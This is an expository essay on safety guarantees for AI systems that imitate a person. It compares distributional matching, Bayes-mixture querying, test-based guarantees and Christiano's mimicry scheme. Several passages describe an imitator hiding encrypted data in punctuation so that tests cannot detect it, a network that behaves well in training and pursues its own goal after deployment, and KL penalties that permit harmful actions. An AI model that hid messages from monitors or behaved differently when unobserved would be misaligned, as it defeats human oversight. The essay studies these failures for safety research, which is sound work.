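Cohen and colleagues' imitator queries Vera when plausible policies disagree, and it doesn't need a definition of harm. As long as her true policy is among those it considers, it is at most twice as likely as Vera to take any given action. If her chance of doing harm is one in a million on every message, the imitator is expected to take at most two harmful actions over a million messages. The factor of two holds even if an adversary picks the messages, but the adversary can steer the conversation into situations where Vera herself would be likely to do harm.

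Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider irreversible harm. The relevant quantity is then the probability of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe, which is the product of the probabilities of avoiding one in each round. A risk of 0.001 per message leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 messages without a catastrophe.

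Asking rarely is provably not enough in general. In one construction, each message is a random point between 0 and 1, a range divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two replies is safe, and knowing which one gives no information about the other sections. With 30,000 sections, the wrong reply can carry an average 1 in 120,000 risk of catastrophe. Over a million messages, a program that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 29,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of those, it has about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while Vera would avoid it with certainty. The adversary doesn't need to control when the messages arrive, and knowing all of them in advance doesn't help the program.

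Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that works under further assumptions. Vera must follow a fixed rule from a known class, and an action she takes in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. The program queries her at random times and uses her answers to reweight the candidate rules. In other rounds, it picks a rule according to these weights. If the current message is too far from every recorded message on which Vera took the proposed action, the program queries her before acting. The random queries limit how many mistakes the program makes, and the distance check limits the risk of each.

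The difference between Vera's and the program's chances of avoiding catastrophe then goes to zero, and so does the share of messages on which the program asks. This holds even if an adversary chooses every message, provided the class has finite Littlestone dimension, meaning an adversary can force only a limited number of mistakes on the best learner.

Some simple classes have no such limit. Suppose Vera accepts every invitation that starts before a cutoff time, which could be any real number. An adversary can always pick a start time within the interval where the cutoff might still lie. For these classes, the theorem requires the adversary to draw messages from a spread-out distribution instead of choosing them exactly. Plaut and colleagues show that some of these classes are manageable even without this restriction, but the general case is open.

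The bounds on the extra chance of catastrophe and on the number of questions both grow quickly with how many numbers describe each message. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds for a million messages are 1% and 100,000 questions if one number describes each message, and 52% and 720,000 questions if ten do. Language models describe a context with thousands of numbers, so the theorem would give a useful guarantee for them only if far fewer numbers were enough to tell which situations are similarly safe.

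## The argument for replacing distributional matching with tests

If a developer can't promise that an imitator matches Vera's whole distribution, passing a class of tests may be the best available promise. To conclude that tests can replace distributional matching, one needs five premises:

1. Nobody can achieve full matching for a trained imitator, or check that they have achieved it.
2. Some feasible test would notice any difference that matters.
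3. A developer can name in advance a class that contains those tests, and can build an imitator that passes them at an acceptable cost.
4. The guarantee holds for the network that the developer actually trained, not only for a special forecasting rule.
5. An imitator that has passed on the record deserves trust in later use.

Total variation distance is the largest gap that any yes-or-no test can have, so distributional matching is also a guarantee about tests, with every possible test included. The argument is about which tests a developer can safely leave out. Premise 2 is easiest to defend if "feasible" includes very powerful tests, but premises 3 and 4 are easiest to defend if the tests are weak.

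### Whether matching is out of reach

The case for premise 1 is that any list of candidate policies probably omits Vera's, and that a developer who got close to her distribution couldn't tell they had done so from the log loss or a realistic number of samples.

One objection is that an imitator doesn't need to be close to her all the time if it asks her whenever it might be far off. Michael Cohen proposed such an imitator in *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online discussion that began before Cohen and colleagues published theirs. It is a Bayes mixture that calculates how much it expects to learn from the person's next action, and it asks her if the amount exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. The expected gain is the average divergence of the candidates $\nu_i$ from the mixture $\xi$, weighted by their current weights $w_i$. If the true policy $\mu$ is on the list with current weight $w$, its term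 can't be larger than the whole sum. So whenever the imitator acts without asking,

$$w\,D(\mu\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\sum_i w_i\,D(\nu_i\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\varepsilon,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D(\mu\,\|\,\xi)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{w}.$$

With a threshold of 0.001 nats and a weight of 0.1, the imitator is within 0.01 nats of Vera whenever it acts alone. With a weight of 0.001, the bound is 1 nat. The developer doesn't know the weight, and if Vera's policy isn't on the list, the bound doesn't apply. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the premise, though the claim that nobody can check for closeness is better supported than the claim that nobody can achieve it, since a network might be close to Vera without anyone being able to show it.

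Premise 1 also leaves open how to train the imitator. *safe training for imitators* compares two methods. The first aims at distributional matching, and scores the imitator by the log probability it gave to the person's actual answer. The second aims at passing tests, and rewards the imitator for fooling another program that tries to tell the imitator's answers from the person's. But a developer can train with the first method and still promise only that the imitator will pass tests, which is the promise Cao and Vempala's theorem supports.

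### Differences that only a stronger reader can see

People usually notice the differences that matter to them. If the program gives away secrets more often than Vera does, her friends will find out. Checking a text is also often much easier than writing it. In one of Cao and Vempala's examples, a program has to find values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. The search may be infeasible, but a small test can check any proposed answer. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rely on a version of premise 2 for the most extreme case. They argue that an imitator that took control of humanity and then let it die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to distinguish from one.

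Yet two distributions can be almost as far apart as possible even when no feasible test can distinguish them. Suppose each of Vera's messages ends with a full stop with probability 1/2, independently of the others. A program could decide the full stops for 1,000 messages by tossing 100 coins and feeding the results into a pseudorandom generator, a procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer sequence. The program can produce at most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{1000}$ patterns Vera can produce, a share of about $10^{-271}$, so the total variation distance is almost 1. Anyone with a list of the program's patterns could tell its output from Vera's almost every time. But compiling that list at a billion patterns per second would take about 40 trillion years, and if the generator is good, there is no feasible shortcut.

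Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, prove that the same can happen when both the writer and the tests are neural networks. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network (the generator) turns random numbers into artificial data, and another (the discriminator) learns to tell them from real data. Chen and colleagues assume that secure pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. For a broad family of target distributions, there are then generators with a fixed number of layers that stay far from the target, although no discriminator of polynomial size can detect this. (The discriminators' output also may not change too steeply with the data.)

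The targets aren't too complicated for a network, since a similar network could produce them perfectly. Chen and colleagues also built a generator of this sort from a published candidate for such a pseudorandom generator. A discriminator trained by standard methods couldn't distinguish its output from uniformly random data.

A defender of premise 2 can answer that these differences don't matter. Computers commonly produce random numbers with pseudorandom generators, so even a program with perfect forecasts of Vera would write only a tiny share of the texts she might write, and nobody is worse off for it. If a feasible test can recognize when a message reveals a secret, a program that passes the test reveals secrets about as often as Vera does.

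This answer assumes that the people and machines affected by the messages can't detect differences that the tests miss. If it is feasible to simulate what happens after a message is sent, then running the simulation and checking the result is itself a feasible test. But the wider world may have more information than the developer, and more computing power, especially if the messages stay in archives for decades.

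Suppose the program uses the full stops to spell out Vera's diary, encrypted with a key that a stranger holds. A thousand messages can carry 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters. The full stops look random to anyone without the key, but the stranger can read the diary. The difference between these full stops and random ones matters a great deal to Vera, and no feasible test could detect it without the key.

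Distributional matching doesn't rule this out either. If the key is a string of random bits as long as the diary entry, and the program uses it only once, the encrypted bits look exactly like fair coin tosses to anyone without the key. The program's messages can then have the same distribution as Vera's. Only the relationship between the messages and the key differs, so either standard would detect the leak only if its comparison included the key.

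Tests with access to the forecasts can catch a cruder version. If the program samples from its stated probabilities, it can spell out a diary only by forecasting with near certainty whether each full stop will appear. About half of these forecasts would be wrong on Vera's real messages, so the program would fail the test because it was overconfident. A hidden message that passed the test would have to come from the random numbers used for sampling, which a developer can generate separately.

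The hidden pattern could also be in Vera's own messages. Suppose she and her sister have agreed on a secret rule for full stops, so that her sister can tell which messages are from her. A program that places full stops at random would seem normal to everyone else, but it would have less than a 0.1% chance of following the rule for ten messages in a row. Her sister's test is small and fast, so premise 2 holds, but premise 3 fails because nobody else could have put that test on a list.

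For everyday messages, extra information seems a bigger threat to premise 2 than extra computing power. A pattern that takes trillions of years to find is unlikely to affect anyone, but a person who has a short secret key could find the same pattern quickly. The premise is plausible only if the tests have access to whatever the affected people know.

### Fixed tests or learned tests

A developer can define the test class by choosing features or by limiting the size of the tests. Classes built from a few features take little compute to satisfy but leave out anything nobody thought of. The class of all tests up to a moderate size includes the sister's test, because some small program has the right key built in, even if no one else knows which program it is. But Cao and Vempala's guarantee for such a class allows the network to run for an astronomically long time.

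It can also be hard to prove that a generator passes. Chen and colleagues consider generators that stretch $m$ random numbers into somewhat more than $m$ outputs. Proving unconditionally that one particular such generator fools even fairly small discriminators with a fixed number of layers would settle a long-standing open problem about the power of circuits. This obstacle applies to generators that use less randomness than they appear to, so an imitator that draws each token with fresh randomness avoids it. Neither the regularity lemma nor defensive forecasting needs an unproven assumption.

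Instead of listing the tests, a developer can train a program to find them. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, describes a scheme of this kind in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. Applied to Vera and some task, such as explaining a recipe clearly, each round goes as follows:

1. Vera and the program both do the task.
2. An evaluator, which is a second learning program, guesses which result came from whom.
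3. The program gets a better score if the evaluator mistakes its work for Vera's. Vera must always do the task properly, but within that limit she tries to make her work look like the program's.

In an ordinary GAN, the real data don't adapt to the generator, but here Vera can avoid whatever the program can't copy. If she likes to add riddles that she makes up by starting from the answer, and the program can't solve them, she can leave them out. This avoids the problem of text that is hard to write from start to finish, provided the task doesn't require such text. The program then no longer imitates how Vera normally writes, but that doesn't matter if the developer only wants the task done in a human way.

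Christiano argues that the program can learn any task within the "intersection" of its abilities and the person's. A task is in the intersection if both can do it in ways that the evaluator can't tell apart. If Vera could move only by walking and the program only by crawling, no task that requires moving would be in the intersection.

To see why, suppose that training has settled down but the program still fails at the task. Vera always succeeds, and Christiano assumes that the evaluator can learn to tell success from failure, so the evaluator can tell Vera from the program. It attributes each way of doing the task to one or the other. The program can't find any of the ways attributed to Vera, or it would have fooled the evaluator while succeeding, and Vera can't find any of the ways attributed to the program. So there is no way of doing the task that both can find.

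The scheme also doesn't need a list of harmful actions. Vera is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so an evaluator that can recognize a catastrophe can treat it as a sign that the program rather than Vera acted, and the program loses if it causes one.

Cohen objected in *Just Imitate Humans?* that the scheme seems no better than plain imitation, and perhaps "the worst of both worlds". Christiano's own account contains a reply. If a task is outside the intersection, the program seems unable to do it in a human-like way at all, so no other method of imitation would do better.

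A more serious problem is that the guarantee depends on the evaluator that training happens to produce. Christiano assumes that the game reaches an equilibrium. He also notes that, in experiments with GANs, the two networks have to stay at roughly the same level of ability. A weak evaluator misses obvious flaws, while one that always recognizes the program gives it little information about which changes would help. Vera must also understand the evaluator's judgments to adapt her work to them.

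Chen and colleagues' result shows that even a perfect equilibrium against all feasible evaluators can leave the imitator far from the person's distribution. This is less of a problem for Christiano, who needs an evaluator that recognizes failure at the task but doesn't need the distributions to match.

A developer can fix a class and still learn the tests, since the regularity lemma's construction already searches a fixed class for successful tests. But an imperfect search may end while a successful test remains in the class. Premise 3 is therefore reasonable for tests that someone can name or a learning algorithm can find, but it isn't true of every test that exists. The sister's test may well be too hard to find without the key.

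### The network the developer actually has

Cao and Vempala's theorem is the best support for premise 4, but it assumes nearly perfect training, and real networks have failed simple tests, such as the entropy test.

Normal training also doesn't include the comparison that the theorem uses. The theorem compares a network whose size is a constant times $j^2$ with one whose size is the same constant times $(j+1)^2$. With $j=1{,}000$, the second network is 0.2% larger. Cao and Vempala mention Llama 3 as an example of ordinary practice, with networks of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, each several times as large as the last. A developer can't infer from a fall in loss between networks that far apart in size whether small tests would succeed against the smaller one.

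The best answer is for the developer to sample replies from the forecasts of Farina and Perdomo's rule instead of the network's own. The finished imitator then has the guarantee even though the network alone doesn't. This works for a class of modest size, as long as the person keeps supplying her real replies. For an ordinary network that no longer learns, premise 4 remains unproven for large classes, and it is false for some simple tests.

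### From the record to later use

Good test results may carry over to new uses. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier work showing that a forecaster that passes suitable tests also does well under many loss functions at once. A user with a new purpose may therefore not need a new forecaster, at least if the cases stay similar.

A program could also behave well while people are testing it and differently afterwards. Cohen and Hutter discuss this as one of six arguments that advanced imitators might cause human extinction. They adapt it from work by Hubinger and colleagues that used examples from another kind of training. In this scenario, part of the network has a goal of its own and recognizes when it is being trained. It lets the rest of the network imitate people accurately so that training won't change it, then pursues its goal after deployment.

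Cohen and Hutter give two reasons to doubt this. First, such a part would need beliefs about a lasting outside world and its own place in it. Training rewards only the accuracy of the current prediction, and a part can help with that prediction without representing anything that happens after the computation ends. Second, the part's only useful function during training would be to approve the imitation. A fixed "yes" would do this equally well, so further training should gradually remove the part or put its parameters to better use. They say this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture.

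Both reasons concern how networks learn. The test record would be the same with or without such a part in the network, unless a test could inspect the weights or create a situation that the network classified as deployment. So even if Cohen and Hutter are right, some of the evidence for premise 5 has to come from outside the test record.

Another of the six arguments is that doing something optimally is a simpler idea than doing it as a human would, so an imitator might learn to act optimally instead. The optimal way to ensure almost any outcome may involve taking control of everything that could interfere. Cohen and Hutter reply that no person has ever behaved like that, even when working very thoroughly, so a good predictor would reject the simpler idea. Their main argument relies on the same fact, since nobody has ever gained total control over humanity.

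But if nobody has ever had such power, no training text shows what a real person would do with it. Cohen and Hutter's claim that very few people would accept human extinction is plausible, but it rests on general knowledge of people, not on records of how people behaved in that situation. One participant in *Just Imitate Humans?* raised a related objection, that people are fairly harmless when they have little power over others and often become less so when they gain it. If so, even an exact copy of Vera would be safe only in situations where Vera herself would be safe.

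Developers also often train a predictive network further to earn rewards, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced system when the original is a Bayesian predictive model of a trusted person.

Suppose Vera would never send a friend's savings to a stranger, but a Bayes mixture gives this action a probability of 0.001 because a few of its candidate models would do it. A program that always sends the money has infinite KL divergence from Vera, but only $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats, from the mixture. A developer who limits divergence from the mixture to 10 nats per conversation would therefore permit the theft. In ordinary use, the mixture might send the money so rarely that the developer would find no warning in the record.

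The usual answer is to keep testing the program during use. In Christiano's scheme, the program occasionally pauses before acting, either at random or because another program suspects a mistake. A person then decides what she would do without seeing the proposed action. The evaluator receives both proposals and guesses which one is hers. The program gains a point if the guess is wrong and loses one if it is right. If the program can't tell which decisions will be checked, it has a reason to act as she would in all of them. This makes premise 5 more plausible, but it relies on continued supervision instead of trust in a past record. That supervision takes the person's time and can miss rare harms.

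### Who relies on which standard

Cohen opened *Just Imitate Humans?* by proposing to record groups of people working at a computer, learn to imitate them, and run many fast copies to help prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. His theoretical argument relied on distributional matching, because the most probable candidate policy eventually merges with the true policy if the true policy is among the candidates. He thought much less would be enough in practice. He could imagine systems that don't quite pass a Turing test but are safe and fairly capable, and he considered complete indifference to human life a very extreme error in a model of a person.

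Other participants doubted that rough imitation would be safe. One argued that an imitator would have to capture human values accurately, which might take more data and computing power than building a dangerous system that pursues its own goals. They also asked what an imitator would do if it worked out that it wasn't human, since the training data wouldn't cover that. Another worried that a network might learn to plan in general before it learned the limits of human planning, and so be dangerous for a while during training.

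Cohen and his critics disagree about which tests matter. Cohen thinks coarse tests are mostly enough, such as whether the system cares if people die. His critics expect small errors to become important in situations far from the training data.

In their later argument, Cohen and Hutter describe the target of training as "indistinguishability from humans". Their argument needs much less, because a single coarse test would catch an imitator that seized control of the world. But the imitator has to pass that test in situations nobody has recorded, which no test-relative guarantee covers. Their confidence comes mainly from what the training aims at. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) argues similarly that an imitator might have a weaker formal guarantee than the cautious agent the paper proposes, but should mostly act as the person would "by virtue of its aim".

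Farina and Perdomo reject closeness as a standard, partly because proofs of it rely on assumptions that nobody can verify. They say that if no computational process can tell a model from the truth, the model effectively is the source of the data. But their theorem covers only a chosen class of tests. In one of their examples, a hidden state changes from one round to the next according to a fixed matrix, plus noise, and the forecaster receives only measurements of it. The forecasts pass every linear test of the recent measurements, even though the method doesn't recover the matrix.

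Those forecasts are enough for someone who needs nothing else, but an engineer who wants to change the system has to know how it works. Likewise, a program can pass its tests on Vera's correspondence without showing how she would respond if her friends started treating her differently.

The four kinds of guarantee compare as follows:

| Guarantee | Main assumption | Adversary | Feedback needed | What it promises |
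|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full matching | The person has a true distribution, and the developer can get close to it | None; it covers conversations like the person's own | None once the imitator is close | The probability of every event is within a stated distance of the person's |
| Bayes mixture bounds | None for log loss; for closeness, the person's true policy is on the list | Any sequence for log loss; for closeness, an adversary may pick the contexts, but the replies follow the person's policy | Every real reply, or replies to queries with a weaker bound | Total log loss within $\ln(1/w)$ of any candidate with prior weight $w$; total divergence of at most $\ln(1/w)$ if the true policy is on the list |
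| Online test-relative guarantee | The developer fixes a class of bounded tests in advance | Adaptive; it may even see the current forecast if the tests are continuous and the rule is deterministic | Every real reply, or a random sample with a larger error | An average gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ on every test in the class |
| Training-time indistinguishability | Training finds nearly the lowest loss among all networks within very generous size and time limits | None; the text comes from a fixed distribution | Training text only | No small test of the next $k$ tokens after real text has an advantage above $\varepsilon$ |
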